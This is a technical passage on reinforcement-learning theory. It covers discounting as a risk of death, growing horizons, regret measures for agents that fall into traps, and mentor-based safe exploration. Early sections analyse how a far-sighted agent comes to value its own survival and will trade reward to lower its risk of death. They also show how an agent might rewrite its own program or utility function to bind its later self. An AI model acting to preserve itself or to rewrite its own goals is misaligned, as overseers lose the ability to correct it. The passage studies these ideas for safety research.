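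If rewards can be both negative and positive, the horizon can determine whether the agent prefers to live or die. Suppose staying alive gives −1/2 for ten steps and then 1/2 forever. This is worth γ^10 − 1/2, which is about −0.15 for γ = 0.9 and 0.40 for γ = 0.99, so only the far-sighted agent prefers to live.

Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its probability of dying goes to zero along the history it experiences, whatever the true probability is. This happens because an agent never observes its own death, only its survival. Suppose it starts with a 1% belief that it cannot die and a 99% belief that it dies with probability 10% at each step. After surviving 50 steps, it gives immortality a probability of 66%, and after 100 steps, 99.7%. It may still believe that actions it hasn't tried would be deadly.

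Under this interpretation, joint AIXI's failure means that it repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to dying immediately when the adversary chooses its actions. Rescaling corrects its predictions in the environment that copies its actions, so the missing probability must have been assigned to the sequence ending.

### Discounting as a chance of death

Geometric discounting has the same effect on choices as a constant risk of death. If an agent doesn't discount but has a 10% chance of dying after each step, it survives to collect a reward j steps away with probability 0.9^j, which is the weight that reward would get under a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

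A risk of death differs from a discount rate when the agent can reduce the risk, because it cannot change a discount rate that its designer has fixed. The longer the agent's horizon, the more valuable self-preservation becomes. Suppose an agent that also discounts can cut its risk of death from 10% to 5% per step by accepting a lower constant reward. It will give up as much as 24% of its reward for this with γ = 0.9, and as much as 45% with γ = 0.99.

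A real agent rarely knows its risk of death. In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that uncertainty about such a risk can produce hyperbolic weights. Suppose the risk per step is constant but unknown, and the agent initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Averaged over these values, the probability of being alive at step t is 1/t. At step 1, a reward j steps away therefore has weight 1/(1 + j). The agent that planned to wait for a larger reward and then took the smaller one had the same weights.

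A Bayesian agent with these beliefs doesn't change its mind in this way. If S(t) is the initial probability of being alive at step t, then once the agent has reached step k, the weight of a later step is

d(k, t) = S(t)/S(k)

The later weights are the first ones rescaled, as the theorem on time-consistency requires. In the earlier example, the agent chose between a reward of 0.7 at step 10 and a reward of 1 at step 11. When the Bayesian agent reaches step 10, having survived so far has raised its estimate of the chance of living one more step to 10/11. It compares 0.7 with 0.909 and waits as planned. It would take the smaller reward only if it forgot the evidence from its survival and returned to its initial estimate of 1/2.

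### A finite life with a growing horizon

With the same beliefs, the agent is certain to die eventually, but its expected lifetime is infinite because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. Mortality alone therefore doesn't guarantee that total expected reward is finite. A prior that gives less weight to very low risks can make the expected lifetime finite. For example, if the probability density of a risk λ is 2λ, the chance of being alive at step t is 2/(t(t + 1)).

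| Belief about the risk of death | Chance of being alive at step t | Effective horizon for ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% after every step | 0.9^(t−1) | 29 steps |
| Constant but unknown, all values equally likely | 1/t | Undefined, because the sum is infinite |
| Constant but unknown, with density 2λ | 2/(t(t + 1)) | 19t steps |
| Certain death after step m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | Shrinks with age |

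The weights in the third row are, up to a constant factor, the ones for which Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal. While it lives, an undiscounted mortal agent with these beliefs makes the same choices as an immortal agent with those weights, provided its actions don't affect its risk of death.

At step 100, this agent estimates its risk of dying after the current step at about 2%. If it knew the risk was 2%, its effective horizon would be about 150 steps. Its actual horizon is 1,900 steps, because much of its expected future reward depends on the possibility that the risk is far lower.

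An agent that knows it cannot outlast step m has a horizon that eventually shrinks. But an agent can be embedded in its environment without knowing m. Its survival is then evidence for a longer life, so its effective horizon can keep growing until it dies.

### Binding a later self

Self-modification also gives an agent a way to deal with inconsistent plans. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that a self-modifying agent that rewrites itself only for a strict increase in value will not choose to change its utility function or discounting. But an agent with a moving horizon has a reason to make such a change if it foresees that its later weights will lead it away from its present plan.

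In the waiting environment, an agent with a moving horizon of two steps can rewrite its program at the start to collect at the next step, receiving 2/3 instead of waiting forever. With a horizon of ten steps, it can get 10/11. The agent that bought a gym membership and then went home could likewise commit itself to exercising, which would turn a loss of 1 into a gain of 1, measured by its initial weights.

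An agent that wrongly expects to keep to its plans sees no benefit in modifying itself to make sure it does, so it keeps procrastinating even with full access to its own code.

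## Do discounting and episodes remove traps or only stop counting them?

Self-modification can help an agent keep its plans, but it can't free the agent from a trap. Theorists often deal with traps by discounting future rewards or dividing the agent's life into episodes. Either method can give a trapped agent a good score, but the agent is better off only if something restores the world after each episode.

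### Four scores for the same fall

Suppose an agent can earn 1 at every step. It does so for nine steps, then enters a trap at step 10 and earns 0 from that step on. Over a life of 1,000 steps, its total reward is 9.

Regret measured from the start is the agent's loss relative to a policy that never enters the trap. It is 991 after 1,000 steps and 999,991 after a million, so the average loss per step approaches 1, the largest possible value.

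Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. With γ = 0.9, the gap at step t is 0.9^(10−t) up to step 10, because the agent's policy is leading it towards the trap. The gap rises from 0.39 at step 1 to 1 at step 10. From step 11 on it is 0, because no policy can earn anything inside the trap. The ten gaps add up to 6.5, so the average gap over the first 1,000 steps is 0.0065, and it keeps falling as the number of steps grows. In this environment the agent meets both the strong and the weak standard.

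PAC analysis counts a step as a mistake if the gap on that step is larger than some ε. An algorithm has sample complexity C(ε, δ) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes never exceeds C(ε, δ). With ε = 0.1, the trapped agent makes ten mistakes, however long it runs, and an agent that chooses hell in the two-world example makes only one.

Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, prove a bound of this kind for Markov decision processes with finitely many states. As Leike reports it, the bound is proportional to

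M · log(1/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)³)

up to logarithmic factors, where M is the number of transitions that have positive probability. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound 1,000 times larger for the same ε and δ. A longer horizon therefore allows more mistakes before the agent has learned, but at no horizon does the count include the time spent in a trap.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) distinguishes two forms of episodic regret. In one, the world returns to its initial state after every episode. In the other, nothing is reset, and the score for each episode compares what the agent does with the best it could still do in that episode, given its earlier behaviour.

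If the 1,000 steps are divided into 50 episodes of 20 steps, the agent loses 11 in the first episode. If the world is then reset and the agent has learned to avoid the trap, its total regret is 11 and it collects 989. Without a reset, its total regret is still 11, because no policy could earn anything in the later episodes, but it collects only 9.

| Measure | After 1,000 steps | After 1 million steps |
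|---|---|---|
| Regret from the start | 991 | 999,991 |
| Average gap, γ = 0.9 | 0.0065 | 0.0000065 |
| Steps with a gap above 0.1, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Episodic regret without resets | 11 | 11 |
| Episodic regret with resets | 11 | 11 |
| Reward collected without resets | 9 | 9 |
| Reward collected with resets | 989 | 999,989 |

Some scores ignore the time an agent spends in a trap. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe these scores as defining regret "relative to prior errors". They consider such scores unsuitable where mistakes are permanent, because a robotic vehicle, for example, can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

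Discounted regret can also be measured from the start, as the discounted value of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy. A fall into a trap at step 10 then adds γ^9 to the regret, which is 0.39 for γ = 0.9 and 0.91 for γ = 0.99. A fall at step 100 adds only 0.00003 for γ = 0.9 and 0.37 for γ = 0.99. Discounting therefore hides traps that the agent enters late, while a comparison from the agent's current situation hides all of them.

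### A finite life is not a reset

Episodic learning works because the world is restored after each episode and the agent keeps what it has learned, not simply because each episode ends. Suppose fifty agents live for 20 steps each, one after another, each in a fresh copy of the world and with no knowledge of the others' experience. If each enters the trap at step 10, they lose 550 in total. A single agent that goes through all fifty episodes, enters the trap at step 10 of the first, and remembers to avoid it afterwards loses only 11.

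A finite life can also make a mistake permanent. If the agent needs 50 steps to climb out of a pit and has only 40 left, the pit is as bad as a trap.

Resets are easy to provide in a video game, but Kosoy points out that they are not available for a spacecraft or in surgery, and that a simulation may leave out details that matter. Kosoy also says that algorithms with good episodic guarantees in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they have a phase of random exploration.

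### Assuming that the agent can recover

The ergodicity assumption rules out traps directly. In the version that Cohen and colleagues describe, the agent can get from every state to every other state with probability 1 by following a suitable policy. This makes it possible to bound regret from the start. Leike cites a bound by Auer and colleagues that, without constants and logarithms, is

d · S · √(A · t)

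where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and t the number of steps. The diameter d is the average number of steps that a policy needs to get from one state to another, for the hardest pair of states. With d = 10, S = 100 and A = 4, the bound is 20% of the maximum reward after 100 million steps and 2% after 10 billion. If there is a trap, no policy can get out of it, so d is infinite and the bound is useless.

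Leike's recoverability condition plays the same part for environments that may depend on the entire past. In symbols, it is

sup_π |E_{π*}[V*(μ, h)] − E_π[V*(μ, h)]| → 0 as t → ∞

where h is the history before step t, π is the policy that the agent has followed until then, and π* is the optimal policy. In the example with the trap, the worst policy enters it immediately, so the difference is 1 at every later step and the environment is not recoverable.

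In a recoverable environment, optimality in mean gives sublinear regret if the discount weights are positive and never increase and the horizon grows sublinearly. If some steps had no weight, the agent could take actions that lose a lot of reward at those steps. If the weights rose and fell, it could do the same at the steps with low weight.

The condition on the horizon comes from the way the proof turns discounted values into total reward. Let d_t be the expected reward that a comparison policy earns at step t, minus what the agent earns. If the normalised discounted sum of these differences stays below ε from step t₀ on, their plain sum over m steps is at most

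t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H_m(ε) · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

Dividing by m gives the loss per step. The last term then vanishes only if the horizon grows more slowly than m. For ε = 0.05 and m = 1 million, the term is 0.00003 with γ = 0.9 and 0.0066 with subgeometric discounting. With a horizon of 19 times the agent's age, it is 21, although the agent can lose at most 1 per step.

This favours short horizons, but recoverability favours long ones. Suppose an agent that could otherwise receive a reward of 1 at every step has just fallen into a pit where the reward is 0 for 50 steps. The agent loses the following share of its value.

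| Step of the fall | Geometric, γ = 0.9 | Geometric, γ = 0.99 | Subgeometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.395 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.395 | 0.22 |
| 1 million | 0.995 | 0.395 | 0.025 |

The loss goes to zero only with subgeometric discounting, whose horizon grows without bound. If such pits are always within reach, replacing this horizon with a bounded one makes the environment unrecoverable, and the theorem no longer applies. A permanent trap would give a loss of 1 everywhere in the table, so no discount function makes it recoverable.

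### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues follow their destruction theorem with an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward or lets the mentor choose. The mentor could be a person or a program that the designers trust, and it doesn't have to be an expert.

Mentee has beliefs about the environment, which may be any computable one, and about the mentor's policy. For every number of steps m, it estimates how much it would learn from m steps under the mentor's control. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. Its prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring goes to zero.

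Cohen and colleagues also prove that, with probability 1,

lim inf [V(Mentee, μ, h) − V(mentor, μ, h)] ≥ 0 as t → ∞

In the long run, then, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same situation, and it may do better. The proof requires a bounded effective horizon for the same reason the proof for Inq does.

The bounded horizon supports the guarantee about reward, but Mentee can still enter a trap while seeking reward if its beliefs are wrong about an action it hasn't seen. The guarantee would then compare Mentee with a mentor in the same trap. Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and only if the mentor is safe.

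They consider a mentor who vetoes dangerous actions a better solution than Mentee if the designers can trust the mentor to recognise the danger. They believe that designers can't rely on this in many complex environments. A mentor may never carry out a disastrous sequence of actions, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent begins it.

The grid experiment with Mentee separates the effect of the mentor from that of the horizon. Mentee had the same discount rate and planning depth as Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, and faced the same kind of grid in which they had fallen into traps. Each step in a trap cancelled the average reward from 40 steps at a dispenser.

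The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the other three agents and more than its mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). The agents had the same horizon, so the difference came from the mentor's knowledge of the traps, which the other agents lacked.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

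In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) also try to make the agent's own actions safer. Their agent lists possible environments from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the listed environments.

Suppose a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent is 97% sure that pulling a lever leads to a reward of 0.6 forever, and gives a 3% chance to it leading to 0 forever. Pulling is worth 0.97 · 0.6 = 0.582 on average, so a Bayes-optimal agent pulls. With β = 0.95 the pessimistic agent pulls too, because the probability of the favourable environment alone exceeds β. With β = 0.98 the agent also considers the deadly environment, so pulling is worth 0 in the worst case and the agent refuses. These choices are the same for every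 γ, because the rewards after the choice are constant.

Such an agent would learn little on its own, so it also has a mentor. At each step, the agent draws an environment and a mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates that policy's value in that environment. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the agent defers to the mentor. If the mentor then pulls the lever and receives 0.6, the agent can rule out the deadly environment and pull the lever itself from then on.

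The agent's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, for any event in a chosen complexity class, the designers can set the hypothesis class and β so that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, the event never happens unless the mentor is the first to cause it. The designers don't need to know how to specify the event.

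This result covers the agent's whole infinite life, so an infinite evaluation period doesn't make disaster certain if the agent is allowed to leave some things untried. The pessimistic agent discounts geometrically, which bounds its effective horizon. Inq's effective horizon is also bounded, but Inq tries everything. The pessimistic agent is safer because it plans for the worst case and has a mentor.

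However, the calculation is intractable in general. The proofs also assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses and that the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

### Guarantees that count the trap

The reward guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent still start from the agent's current situation. Kosoy instead bounds discounted regret from the first step, so falling into a trap at step 10 adds γ^9 to regret. This amount approaches 1 as γ approaches 1, so regret can go to zero only if the agent almost always avoids early traps.

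Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an advisor. It has N hypotheses, each describing a finite-state Markov decision process and the advisor's policy in it. The advisor must never enter a trap and, in every state, must have at least some fixed probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. An advisor who chooses at random among safe slot machines satisfies the second condition, so an agent that always delegated could do badly.

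From time to time, the agent samples a hypothesis from its beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers, which makes the action safe under all of them. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does. The agent also discards hypotheses that have become very improbable, and the regret bound includes the small risk of discarding the true one.

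The regret is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If 1 − γ becomes 10,000 times smaller, the horizon becomes about 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls to a tenth, and the number of delegations rises only about tenfold. The guarantee improves as the horizon grows without limit, the opposite of what one would expect if long horizons caused the danger. However, the constant depends on N, and the designer has to adjust the algorithm to a particular γ in advance.

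A finite list of hypotheses and states is a strong assumption, since real situations rarely repeat exactly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that may never face the same situation twice but can ask a mentor what to do. The agent tries to maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds, which is the product of its chances in each round.

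Local generalisation is the assumption that advice for one situation also works in similar ones. If the agent is in situation x but takes the mentor's action for situation x′, that action's risk differs from the right action's risk by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

Even with this assumption, occasional help may not be enough. They prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even though the mentor never would. Their construction divides the possible situations into many small sections, and advice about one section reveals nothing about the others.

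For example, with L = 1, T = 1 million and about 32,000 sections, an agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in most sections. It is wrong about half the time, so it makes nearly 500,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries an average risk of about 1 in 126,000, which leaves the agent with about a 2% chance of survival.

The result is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, meaning that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or that it has finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many patterns of choices the policies in a class can produce. If n numbers describe a situation, the agent's extra risk over all T rounds falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)), up to a logarithmic factor. Its rate of asking questions also goes to zero.

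That paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an irreversible world, with one attempt and no discounting. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues shows that it can in Markov decision processes, including ones with infinitely many states. It defines regret by comparing the agent with the mentor when each starts from the same state and runs separately for T steps. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the regret is T − 1.

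The agent uses a standard algorithm to predict the mentor's choice. It asks for help if the mentor has not taken the predicted action in any recorded situation within a distance of T^(−1/(n+1)) from the current one. For n = 1, this distance is 0.03 when T is 1,000 and 0.001 when T is 1 million, so an agent with a longer life needs a closer precedent.

The proof divides regret into two parts. One part comes from reaching worse states than the mentor does, and the other from acting worse than the mentor would in the states the agent does reach. Together they are at most T + 1 times the total extra risk in the catastrophe problem. With this algorithm the extra risk falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the regret grows like

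T · T^(−1/(2n+2)) = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

again apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of questions grows at the same rate. Without constants and logarithms, the regret bound per step is as follows.

| Numbers describing a situation | T = 1 million | T = 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| n = 10 | 53% | 28% |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The agent also has to judge distances between situations perfectly and know the class that contains the mentor's policy.

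The bounded horizon can't explain this result, because all T steps count equally and the guarantee improves as T grows. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. A mentor and local generalisation can replace that assumption without worsening the exponent.

| Agent | Horizon in the guarantee | Requirement on the mentor | Does the reward guarantee count time in a trap? |
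|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Bounded | Policy is among the agent's hypotheses | No |
| Pessimistic agent | Bounded | Policy is among the agent's hypotheses | No, but a separate theorem covers first-time events |
| Delegative agent | Grows as γ approaches 1 | Never enters traps and sometimes acts optimally | Yes |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | All T steps, for any T | Policy from a known, learnable class | Yes |

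### Caution without a mentor

A mentor may not always be available. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) describes a "Reversibility Shield" for agents that learn without resets. The shield estimates the discounted probability that the agent could return to its starting conditions after an action, and allows the action only if the estimate is at least a threshold τ.

The discounting makes slow recoveries look like risky ones. If the agent is certain to return in k steps, the estimate is γ^(k−1). With τ = 0.5, the shield allows actions from which the agent is guaranteed to return within 7 steps for γ = 0.9, or within 69 for γ = 0.99. For either γ, it also allows an action that has a 50% chance of returning the agent immediately and otherwise traps it forever. A shorter horizon therefore blocks more actions that the agent could safely undo, but still allows one that could trap it.

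The shield also needs outside information. It depends on an oracle to label the states the agent can't leave, and on a recovery policy to get back.

Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents might instead learn caution from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people do after serious food poisoning, though their model doesn't yet include this. Cohen and colleagues draw a comparison with childhood, in which parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic. A child can recover from a broken arm, but parents try to prevent accidents with no recovery, such as a broken neck, until the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.
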